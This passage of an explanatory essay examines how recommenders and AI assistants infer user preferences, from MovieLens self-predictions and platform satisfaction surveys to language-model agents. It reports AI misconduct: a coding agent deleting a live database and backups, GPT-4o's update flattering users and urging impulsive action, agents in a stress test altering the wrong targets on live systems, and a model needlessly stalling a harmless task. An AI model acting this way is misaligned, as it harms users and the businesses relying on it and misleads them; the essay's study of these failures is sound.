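The opposing view goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that much useful knowledge is scattered among individuals and that no central authority can collect it all. A record of someone's past ratings doesn't include other things they may know, such as that a film's trailer didn't interest them or that a friend with similar taste loved the film. In addition, much of the evidence for the crowd view comes from people predicting somebody else's taste or behaviour, so it doesn't show how well they would predict their own.

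### Guessing your own rating

Chen and colleagues tested the two views with data from MovieLens, a non-commercial site run by a University of Minnesota research lab, where members rate films from half a star to five stars. Between March 2023 and May 2024, the lab used the homepage to ask members whether they had seen a particular film. If they hadn't, the lab asked how they thought they would rate it and how sure they were.

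Members made 26,020 guesses about films they said they had not seen. In 551 cases, involving 277 members, they rated the film at least a day later. The researchers left out 284 ratings that came sooner. Most of those came within half an hour, too soon to have watched a film, so the members had probably just remembered seeing it.

The researchers compared each guess with predictions from MovieLens's own recommender and from recommenders they trained on up to 33 million ratings. One of these, matrix factorization, describes each person and each film with a list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. Another, the neighbourhood model, predicts a rating from the member's ratings of the most similar films. A combined model used all these predictions along with facts such as the film's age and genre.

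| Predictor | Correlation with later rating | Average error in stars | Films in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The member | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| Combined model | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |
| Neighbourhood model | 0.56 | 0.73 | 67% |
| Matrix factorization | 0.54 | 0.73 | 64% |
| MovieLens's recommender | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |

A correlation of 1 would mean that predictions and ratings rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean no such relationship. The last column shows how often each predictor correctly ordered two films that the same member had rated differently, which random guessing would do 50% of the time.

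To explain where the members' advantage might come from, the researchers divide a rating into four parts:

rating = q + μ + τ + ε

Here q is the film's general appeal, μ is how generously the member rates, τ is how well the film suits this member, and ε is chance variation between occasions. Suppose a film's general appeal is worth 3.5 stars and a member usually rates half a star above other people. If the film's fit with their taste adds 0.8 and a bad evening takes off 0.3, they give it 4.5 stars.

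A recommender with plenty of data can estimate a film's quality (q) and a member's generosity (μ) well, but it can learn the member's particular taste (τ) only as far as past ratings reveal it. Nobody can predict the random part (ε). When the researchers subtracted estimates of q and μ, the members' guesses still correlated 0.63 with what was left, while no machine's predictions correlated above 0.47. The members therefore knew more than which films are good and how generously they rate.

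Adding a member's guess about a film to the combined model's other inputs cut its mean squared error by 26%. This counters the strongest version of the crowd view, that a person's guess only repeats what the data already show. Summaries of the member's earlier guesses about other films, including similar ones, added no detectable improvement, so a site apparently can't ask a few questions once and reuse the answers for every film.

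The crowd view does better when the task is to rank one member's films, which is most of what a homepage needs to do. The trained recommenders and the person did not differ significantly on this task, but the comparison included only 77 members and could easily have missed a real difference of a few percentage points.

MovieLens's own recommender ordered pairs of films little better than chance, and did worse than ranking them by average rating, which put 62% of pairs in the right order. But the test was hard for the recommender because 445 of the 551 films came from the hundred it had ranked highest for the member, so it had already predicted that the member would like nearly all of them.

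The algorithms also predicted ratings at least as well as members did for old, heavily rated films. In 238 cases, a member said they hadn't seen a film that they had rated at least a month earlier, typically about four years earlier. Their guesses correlated 0.67 with the forgotten ratings, compared with 0.70 for matrix factorization and 0.73 for the neighbourhood model. Half of these films had nearly 19,000 ratings or more, and the members were among the site's heaviest users. By contrast, for the third of films in the main sample with the fewest ratings, members' guesses correlated 0.65 with their later ratings, compared with 0.41 for matrix factorization.

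The forgotten ratings help rule out another explanation, that members rated films to match their guesses. Members had given those ratings before they guessed, although a faint memory of the film might have influenced the guess.

A rating is still something people say, which gives the member an advantage that the checks don't remove. Someone may expect to give a solemn documentary five stars and do so after watching it, yet prefer a sitcom on most evenings. The study would count that prediction as perfect. It shows that people can predict their own ratings, which is useful to a site that recommends films by predicted rating. But a feed has to choose something a tired person will want to watch late at night, and their ratings may not predict that.

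### The people who did not answer

MovieLens showed its question 3.0 million times, and members left 98.8% of the prompts unanswered. The study collected about one guess for every 115 prompts, and only one in seven of the members who saw a prompt ever made a guess. If members looked at each prompt for half a second, each guess took nearly a minute of their combined attention, most of it from people who got nothing in return.

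Members also chose which films to watch and rate. They later rated 10.2% of the films they had guessed they would give five stars, but only 0.6% of those they had guessed they would give one star. Chen and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to the kinds of guess that rarely led to a rating. After the correction, members' guesses still did better than the best trained recommender in that comparison, with a correlation of 0.75 against 0.54.

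This correction covers guesses that weren't followed by a rating, but it can't cover members who never guessed. They may have ignored the question because they had no idea what they would think of the film. MovieLens members are also enthusiasts who rate many films, so they may know their own taste unusually well. The study is good evidence that asking works for people who are willing to answer, but weaker evidence that it works for everyone else.

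### Asking after the video instead

A question that takes five seconds to answer adds less than 0.1% to the time spent on a two-hour film, but 25% to the time spent on a 20-second clip. Video platforms therefore tend to ask only occasionally, and about something the person has just watched.

YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time they spent on it as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. It also asks why they gave a high or low rating. According to Social Media Today's *YouTube provides new overview of how its video recommendation systems work*, the company sends millions of surveys a month. YouTube's help page still lists the responses among the signals the company uses.

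Most views have no survey response, so YouTube trained a model to predict what each viewer would have said. YouTube keeps some real responses out of the training data and checks the predictions against them. The surveys also help it interpret behaviour. If someone shares every video they watch, even those they rate one or two stars, the system learns to give their shares little weight.

The responses YouTube holds back to check its model also come from people who answer surveys, so the model could predict those responses very well and still be wrong about everyone else.

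*Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) reports this problem in a large, unnamed Google recommender. Users answered about 2% of its surveys, and they were more likely to answer when they were more satisfied.

Suppose a platform surveys 1,000 satisfied people, of whom 3% reply, and 1,000 dissatisfied people, of whom 1% reply. It gets 30 satisfied answers and 10 dissatisfied ones, and concludes that 75% of its users are satisfied when the true figure is 50%. The platform can correct this by dividing each answer by the probability of getting it. Each satisfied answer then counts as about 33 people and each dissatisfied one as 100, which brings the estimate back to 50%.

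Google's researchers trained a model to estimate these probabilities from facts about the user, the item and the circumstances, such as the device. In a live test, using the corrected predictions to rank recommendations reduced unsatisfying experiences, especially among people who seldom answered surveys. But the method can correct only for differences that appear in those facts. If the model has the same data about two people and the annoyed one is less likely to reply, the method will still undercount annoyance.

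### One answer in more than 10,000 views

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, uses survey answers to train its ranking model continuously. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a small panel at the bottom of the video with the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" and the choices "Satisfied", "Dissatisfied" and "Uncertain". The panel appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, and it doesn't stop the video.

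Kuaishou shows the question on about 0.5% of views, and people click on fewer than 2% of the panels, so fewer than one view in 10,000 produces a click. But every view produces data about whether the person watched or skipped.

This imbalance causes trouble in training. A neural network learns by slightly adjusting its internal numbers after each batch of examples. If survey answers and behaviour adjust the same numbers, the thousands of adjustments from behaviour will outweigh the one from a survey. Li and colleagues keep the two kinds of adjustment separate in three steps.

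1. They attach a small add-on to the main model. Where the main model turns its input x into Wx, the add-on computes BAx, with W, B and A all being tables of numbers. B and A are long and thin, so they contain far fewer numbers than W. If W had 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, for example, it would hold a million numbers, while an add-on eight columns wide would hold 16,000. A small set of numbers is easier to train on scarce answers.

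2. Two branches of the network then read the sum, Wx + BAx. One learns from behaviour and the other learns to rank videos that people called satisfying above those they didn't. Both can use the whole sum, but the behaviour branch can't alter the add-on, and the survey branch can't alter W.

3. A further training step takes a video that someone preferred in the survey and one they liked less, and pushes the main model to favour the first more strongly. It uses the survey branch as a point of comparison. The feed itself uses only the main model's ranking.

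The engineers can adjust the strength of this last step. Increasing it improved the rankings up to a point, then made them worse, probably because the main model was losing too much of what it had learned from behaviour.

Li and colleagues tested the system for seven days in two parts of the platform, using 5.1% of its main traffic.

| Change compared with the existing system | First part | Second part |
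|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Videos forwarded | +2.18% | +2.05% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.04% | +0.04% |

The changes are small but consistent, and small changes matter on a platform this large. But Kuaishou didn't have to choose between satisfaction and watch time, and neither did YouTube when it demoted tabloid-style videos.

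A week of immediate reactions may also miss regret. People are asked while the video is playing, when the impulsive self in Kleinberg's model is in control. Someone who taps "Satisfied" on each of 60 videos may still wish the next morning that they had gone to bed. The researchers chose to measure the immediate experience, and they checked their survey by showing that people engaged more than usual with videos they called satisfying. This is only partly reassuring, because a survey that agreed perfectly with behaviour would add no new information.

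### Choosing the question

Facebook's engineers surveyed people about how well videos on Reels, its short-video feed, matched their interests, and used the answers to check what they had been inferring from behaviour. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that when the company's earlier rules classed a video as a match, the person agreed only 48.3% of the time. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2%. It also found 66.1% of the videos that did match, up from 45.4%.

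In live tests with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The new model is still wrong in more than a third of the cases where it predicts a match. Much of its input is the main system's existing predictions about what people will do, so the behavioural data already contained more information about people's interests than the old rules had extracted, but the engineers needed some survey answers to learn how to interpret it.

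The answers also depend on the question. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, another team at Meta, compared three questions in *Retentive Relevance* (2026), collecting about 59,000 to 76,000 responses to each across 18 countries. They asked whether a video matched people's interests, whether it was worth their time, and how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. Unlike Kuaishou, they also asked about videos that people had skipped. Answers about returning correlated only 0.58 with answers about interests and 0.63 with answers about time, so a feed would favour somewhat different videos depending on which question its makers used.

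The question about returning predicted whether people came back the next day better than the other two questions or the usual engagement signals did, especially for people with little history on the platform. Asking has an advantage with new users because a feed has little data on their behaviour.

But an answer that predicts whether people will return doesn't necessarily show that they are satisfied. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) points out that people may come back out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives. The guest who can't stop eating the chips could honestly say they are "very likely" to return for more. So a company can ask users how likely they are to return, get truthful answers and end up with the same goal it had before.

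### Telling the feed what to show

Requests let users choose the subject instead of answering questions a company chose for a survey. On Threads, Meta's text-based social network, people had begun addressing posts to the algorithm, and Mark Zuckerberg credited them with the idea for a feature called Dear Algo. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) announced it on 11 February for the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. Users write "Dear Algo" in a public post, followed by what they want to see more or less of, and Threads adjusts their feed for three days. They can also repost someone else's request to apply it to their own feed.

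Threads turns down some requests, mainly because the app doesn't allow or recommend the content or doesn't have enough of it, according to Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, quoted in Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*. PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* reports that Meta has not explained how it weighs a request against a user's behaviour or what happens when two requests conflict.

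The three-day limit suits the examples Meta gives, such as following a live basketball game or avoiding posts about a television show the user hasn't caught up on. It would also have suited the man whose thermostat treated his daughter's visit as a permanent change. But someone trying to give up gambling would have to publicly renew the request about 120 times a year.

Instagram's version, Your Algorithm, shows people a list of their predicted interests and lets them add or remove topics. Instagram began testing it on Reels in October 2025, then extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and to the main feed in June, according to Social Media Today.

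In an essay reproduced in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm*, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote that people once shaped their feeds by choosing whom to follow, but recommended posts from strangers have largely taken over. The system learns from what people tap and watch, he wrote, "but you don't really get to tell it what you want." He thinks this is part of why people are uneasy about social media.

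He also gives a technical reason for acting now. Ranking systems store each post as a set of coordinates, with similar posts close together, and people can't read those numbers. Language models can describe a cluster of posts in words, such as "men's fashion", which gives users something they can accept or reject.

Social Media Today's writer doubted that it would matter, because "People won't use it, of course". The article argues that Meta is counting on low use, since recommendations drive its growth in engagement, which widespread editing could reduce. Neither Meta's announcement of Dear Algo nor Mosseri's essay gives any figures for use or effect, so outsiders can't yet tell whether the writer is right.

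Experience with older controls supports the doubt. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) treats preferences that people set directly as the best evidence of what they value in the long run, but says only a fraction of users typically adopt such controls. Some don't know they exist, as Liu and colleagues found with YouTube's "Not interested" button. Better placement could help, as it did in Mozilla's experiment. Mosseri seems to agree, since The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026) describes prototypes that open the topic list when someone pulls down on the feed.

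Some people want something the list doesn't offer. Engadget's *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* notes that users can't use the list to ask for more posts from accounts they follow. Meta offers a separate chronological feed of those accounts, according to its *User Control*, but people have to switch to it.

Even a company that wants to honour requests has to decide how far to follow them when users' behaviour points the other way, as when someone asks for no sport and then clicks on every football story. Higley, Burke and colleagues (2025) describe facing this problem with a personalised news email in *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us*. They let subscribers rate their interest in 14 topics, but found no published news research that combined declared interests with clicks. They produced one ranking based on topics and another based on clicks,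 then merged the two. They judged whether the mixture was right mostly by looking at the results themselves.

### Answers that go out of date

People's answers also change. When MovieLens members guessed twice about the same film, at least a month apart, their guesses had a correlation of 0.80. Even when they had seen the film and rated it twice, typically about three years apart, they gave exactly the same rating only 49% of the time.

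Older guesses were less useful for ordering films. When members rated films at least 90 days after guessing, their guesses put 56% of pairs in the right order, compared with 66% for matrix factorization and 73% for the neighbourhood model. Only 27 members had enough ratings for this comparison, so the exact figures are uncertain. The guesses still correlated more strongly with the ratings themselves.

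Confidence is a poor guide to which answers will last. Among members who made the same guess, later ratings fell 0.40 stars further below it for those who were completely sure than for those who were least sure. Once the researchers had the guess, also asking people how certain they were barely improved the predictions.

Records of behaviour go out of date too, and a person can often correct them faster than a system can. Someone who has just taken up climbing can say so immediately, while a feed based only on behaviour can't adjust until they come across a climbing video. Someone who has lost interest in a subject can say so before skipping dozens of videos about it.

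### When a question is worth asking

The evidence for asking is stronger than the evidence for watching when a person is considering a single item that takes a while and that few others have rated. The best example is an obscure two-hour film. The person can answer in seconds, they may know something the records lack, and a bad choice would waste their evening.

The evidence favours watching over asking when a system has a long record of the person and needs to rank well-known things. Watching is also the only practical way to choose among thousands of short videos, because asking about each one would take too long. For those videos, live tests at Kuaishou and Facebook support asking a few people and using their answers to interpret everyone's behaviour. However, both companies ran the tests themselves and measured success partly by their own surveys.

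There is the least evidence about open-ended requests, such as those made through Dear Algo. An explicit refusal can have a strong effect, as the audits of YouTube and TikTok showed, but nobody outside Meta knows whether three days of requested posts leave people more satisfied. Chen and colleagues suggest an experiment for MovieLens that would also work here. It would randomly vary whether the platform asks people what they want and whether it uses their answers. If people who make requests are happier even when the platform ignores them, the benefit comes from feeling heard.

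## Do assistants built on language models misread people in the same ways?

An assistant built on a language model, such as ChatGPT, goes through the same loop as a keyboard or a thermostat, but it starts with a much better signal. The man whose thermostat learned the wrong lesson from his daughter's visit could have told such an assistant to keep the house cooler until she left, a time limit he couldn't express by turning a dial.

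People leave things out of their requests to assistants, as they do when they write rules for a smart home, and the model fills the gaps with whatever its training makes likely. Its mistakes can do more damage when the assistant works as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools such as email, files and servers. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at PocketOS in which an agent, reportedly working on a test version of a system, deleted the live database and its backups, disrupting the car-rental businesses that relied on them.

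### Flattery that did well in tests

The best-documented case of an assistant misreading users on a large scale had a familiar cause, a proxy for satisfaction. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model used in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter people. The model also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

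In one stage of training, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer.

Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model can criticise it honestly or praise it. The scores here are invented.

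| Response | Main reward | Thumbs reward | Total if thumbs count half | Total if thumbs count fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest criticism | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.30 |
| Flattery | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.40 |

Flattering answers score higher overall once thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings count for more than three-quarters as much as the main reward. Even perfectly accurate ratings can lead to the wrong result if they count for too much, as with replies in a feed.

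OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly on the cause. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the flattery to too much attention to short-term feedback. The second account, published on 2 May, describes several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It also found that memory of earlier conversations made flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. This was an early assessment, so the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed but may not have been the whole cause.

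Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard sets of questions, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests specifically measured flattery. OpenAI relied on the users' reaction and launched the model, which it later called "the wrong call".

The trial with users was a weak check because OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs ratings, the same evidence used to train the update. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, they will also do so in the trial, and testing the model on more people would only have made the misleading result more precise. Flattery is also hard to recognise as an error. Someone told that their business plan is excellent may believe it, just as a typist may miss a wrong word that fits the sentence.

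By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI saw that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could undo the change for everyone within days because it ran the model on its own servers, whereas geneticists had waited 19 years for a setting in Excel. Running the model this way had also allowed OpenAI to release the flattering version over two days to a service with 500 million weekly users.

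OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery to its launch process, and would let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when trials with users looked good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, try some updates on volunteers first, and announce even subtle changes. In its first account, it promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. These plans were sensible, but OpenAI made them in the week of the failure, too early to show how well they worked.

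### When a question is worth more than a guess

The flattering model gave people too much of what they seemed to like. A more ordinary mistake is to answer an ambiguous question as if it had only one meaning.

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions, 575 of which were ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised the ambiguous ones reasonably well, often 60–80% of the time. But when asked the question itself, the models almost always answered it. Even Anthropic's Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less often.

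The title overstates how perceptive the models were. Most did noticeably worse at recognising clear questions, so part of their success came from calling too many questions ambiguous. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, are also old. A wrong guess about a film does little harm, since the user can reply "I meant the 1982 one". Naming all three actresses would be better than guessing or asking.

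Asking becomes more valuable when the user can answer in words. The usual calculation assumes a yes-or-no question. An assistant can instead ask "What would you like me to do?" and then do it. Let b again be the benefit of doing the right thing, c the harm of a wrong action and a the harm of interrupting. If the user answers clearly and the assistant can do what they say, an open question is worth b − a, however poor the assistant's first guess was. Acting without asking is better only when

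p > 1 − a/(b + c)

where p is the probability that the guess is right. With b = 1, c = 4 and a = 0.2, the threshold is 0.96.

| Probability of being right | Value of acting | Value of a yes-or-no question | Value of an open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −3.50 | −0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | −1.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

A system limited to yes-or-no questions should do nothing when its guess is only 10% likely to be right, but an assistant that can hold a conversation should ask an open question. Open questions take more effort to answer, so a yes-or-no question can still be better when the guess is fairly good. For instance, if the penalty for asking an open question rises to 0.5, the yes-or-no question is better when the guess is 85% likely to be right.

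The case for asking users what they mean is strongest when a wrong guess wastes a lot of time, as with deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) first looked at how three junior researchers used one of these agents over two weeks, rewording each query until the report satisfied them. In 176 of 203 cases, the final query contained information missing from the first. They had most often left out the scope, such as a place or period, followed by precise technical terms and preferences about the answer.

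Wen and colleagues then removed such details from three sets of research questions and gave them to three agents. With all the details gone, the reports' scores fell by between 26% and 65%, depending on the agent and the set of questions. The agents' citations were no less accurate. One full question was about using the drug tranexamic acid to stop bleeding after a tonsil operation. Without the mention of tonsils, the agent wrote mainly about people coughing up blood, which is a real use of the drug but not the one the user had in mind.

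An agent based on GPT-5.4 asked for clarification on 13–18% of the vaguest questions, and the other two agents asked on 2% or fewer. If a good report saves its reader an hour, a wrong one wastes ten minutes, and a clarifying question takes half a minute to answer, then by the formula above an agent should start without asking only if it is more than 99% sure of what the reader wants.

The drop in scores partly reflects how the test worked, because the researchers judged each report against details the agent had never seen. Even a more skilled agent could not have known about the tonsils. One of the agents also came from a service that didn't support follow-up messages, which may help explain why it rarely asked questions.

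Agents sometimes noticed that something was missing, stated an assumption and carried on. In three of the four conditions, the reports they wrote this way lost more quality than those where the agent noticed nothing missing, perhaps because agents mostly noticed the worst gaps. Stating the assumption still helps readers by showing them where to look for a mistake, as the iPhone does when it underlines a word it has corrected.

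### Which old branch?

A wrong report wastes time, but an agent that acts on a vague instruction may destroy something. Ji and colleagues tested this risk with 69 tasks in software development and operations, such as deleting an old branch (a separate line of work on a program's code). They wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each task, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it identified the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. They ran all 2,208 instructions on five combinations of a model and a coding tool, in isolated environments with confirmation prompts switched off.

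Results depended most on how clearly the instruction named the target. When it named the target exactly, 68% of the runs in which an agent acted were entirely correct. When it used a vague reference that matched several things, such as "the old one", only 9% were entirely correct, and the agent touched something it shouldn't have in 75% of those runs. The agents often picked a plausible candidate from what they could see, much as a camera picks one of several cyclists.

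The more damage an action could do, the surer an agent should be before taking it. If a wrong deletion in a shared live system does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, an agent that can't ask needs to be 99% sure before deleting. But the agents acted almost as often when the instruction indicated a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it indicated a contained one (65.5%).

Only the wording of the instruction conveyed this danger, and the models were mostly small, so stronger models may do better. The researchers call it a stress test and don't offer its rates as a forecast of accidents. Still, the result is worrying because it concerns the part of the calculation that matters most when an action can't be undone.

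The agents asked for clarification in between 1.7% and 44.5% of runs, depending on the combination of model and coding tool. The same OpenAI model asked in 32% of runs with Codex, OpenAI's own tool, but in 10.5% with another. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex made it easier for the model to ask. If so, the product's design matters here too, as it did with YouTube's buttons for rejecting a video.

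Training can also make agents ask more often. *CLEAT* (2026) reports an agent that asked a question before answering 85.6% of vague instructions, and correctly judged whether to ask in about 84% of all cases, including clear ones. Judging when to ask is harder than asking often. In a case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 had a complete order number but delayed a harmless task to ask for a customer account number it didn't need. In another, a Claude Opus model had to "finalize" something, which could have meant saving it or sending it. The model chose to save it, which was the safer guess, but didn't mention the other possibility, so the user would not have learned that there had been a choice.

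### What does "turn off the kitchen" mean?

Vague instructions are normal at home, where people expect a few words to be enough. Amazon, Google and Apple have all rebuilt their voice assistants on language models, as Alexa+, Gemini for Home and Siri AI. Google's announcement, *Gemini for Home*, described the older Assistant, which Gemini was replacing on Google's speakers and displays, as "a transactional tool, not a collaborative partner."

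Early access to Gemini for Home began in the United States on 28 October 2025. Once a home switches, compatible devices use Gemini instead of the old Assistant for everyone who lives there, according to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*. That November, Android Central's *This Google Home update improves Gemini's voice assistant and simplifies AI descriptions* reported that some early users found Gemini less helpful than the old Assistant.

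Google publishes notes on its fixes every couple of weeks, and they describe many commands that Gemini had misread. In its March notes, Google (2026) said that "turn off the kitchen" now affected only the lights. This is a sensible reading, because a user who also wanted the radio off can give a second command, whereas turning off a slow cooker could ruin dinner. "Turn off all lights" now applied only to the home the person was in, which matters if someone else is using the lights in the person's second home.

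In the same update, Google used information from the manufacturer to help Gemini recognise that a device named "Table Glow" was a lamp, so that the lamp would respond when someone asked for the lights. A person in the room can see that Table Glow is a lamp, but a language model has to be given that information, however well it understands English.

Other fixes concerned words with more than one plausible meaning. Oberoi (2026), in *Gemini for Home is finally learning that 'stop' means stop*, reports that Gemini had sometimes taken "stop" as a request to end the conversation when the person wanted to silence an alarm or stop music. Google had made "stop" end conversations more quickly earlier in the year, according to Android Authority, though nobody has shown that this change caused the later trouble. Gemini had also responded to requests for "relaxing music" with sounds such as rain instead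 of music.

Assistants built on language models still have some of the old problems. Schenck (2026) reports in *Google is cleaning up Home's messiest bugs* that in late October 2026 Google was still fixing speakers that said "sorry, I didn't understand" when nobody had spoken to them. Amazon's laughing speakers had likewise responded to commands that nobody gave. A language model can interpret a command only after the speaker has correctly detected one. The same fixes covered confusion between ordinary timers and sleep timers, which stop music or video after a while, and alarms whose volume was wrongly set to zero. The silent alarms seem to be a plain fault rather than a misreading of the user.

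These notes list problems Google chose to fix and give no rates, so they can't show whether Gemini misreads people more often than the old Assistant did. *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that turning off lights and setting timers were still "recurring headaches" in early November. Two weeks later, *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats* (Keverenge, 2026) described some users as warming to the assistant, especially after it became faster.

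### Easy tasks that the best models still get wrong

Someone who asks an assistant to turn on the lights every evening cares more about whether it works every time than about what it can do at its best. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of reliability with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four close variants, and the researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times.

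The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model would get all four variants in a group right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure.

If a model were right 97% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would get 16 out of 16 only 61% of the time. The models did better because their mistakes were partly concentrated in the same questions. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on one try and 97.5% on four tries in a row at the same question. When it failed a question, it usually failed again, so repeating the question would seldom have helped. Asking a slightly different version often would have, since among the 12 best models, most of the groups with any failure had failures on only one of the four variants.

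These figures exaggerate how often an ordinary user would see a mistake, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Most of the wrong answers (73%) came from errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. A model can interpret a request correctly and still miscount the mugs, just as a camera can follow the right setting and still mistake a branch for a bird.

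In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model came closer to misreading the person. It accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of a question whose details had changed, for example by giving the textbook solution to an altered riddle. Like a keyboard that changes "far" to "fat", it gave more weight to what people usually write than to what this person wrote.

When Anthropic's models failed a question, they expressed doubt or offered an alternative in 39% of cases, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Doubt gives users a reason to check an answer only if models express it more often when they are wrong. Kelly and colleagues didn't measure doubt in correct answers, so they couldn't tell whether the models did this.

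### Corrections that come with a reason

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default needs the user's approval for each action. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they had not simply stopped paying attention.

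Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is encouraging compared with Ji and colleagues' results, but complex tasks aren't necessarily dangerous, and Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. Of its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 13% were to clarify a vague request.

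Asking users to approve every action may not protect them much. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of those actions may have been fine, but someone who has approved the last 20 prompts without a problem is unlikely to read the next one carefully.

A user who doesn't interrupt an agent may have missed a mistake, as may a user who leaves a word uncorrected, but the agent's mistake can go unnoticed for much longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand of Claude Code's turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. If the agent misunderstands the task in the first five minutes of a 45-minute turn and the user comes back only at the end, the other 40 minutes may be wasted.

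When people interrupt an agent, they often explain why. Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical information or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 5%, the user had changed the requirements partway through. Because users say what they want instead, an assistant's makers can often tell its mistakes from users' changes of mind, which a keyboard's makers can't do.
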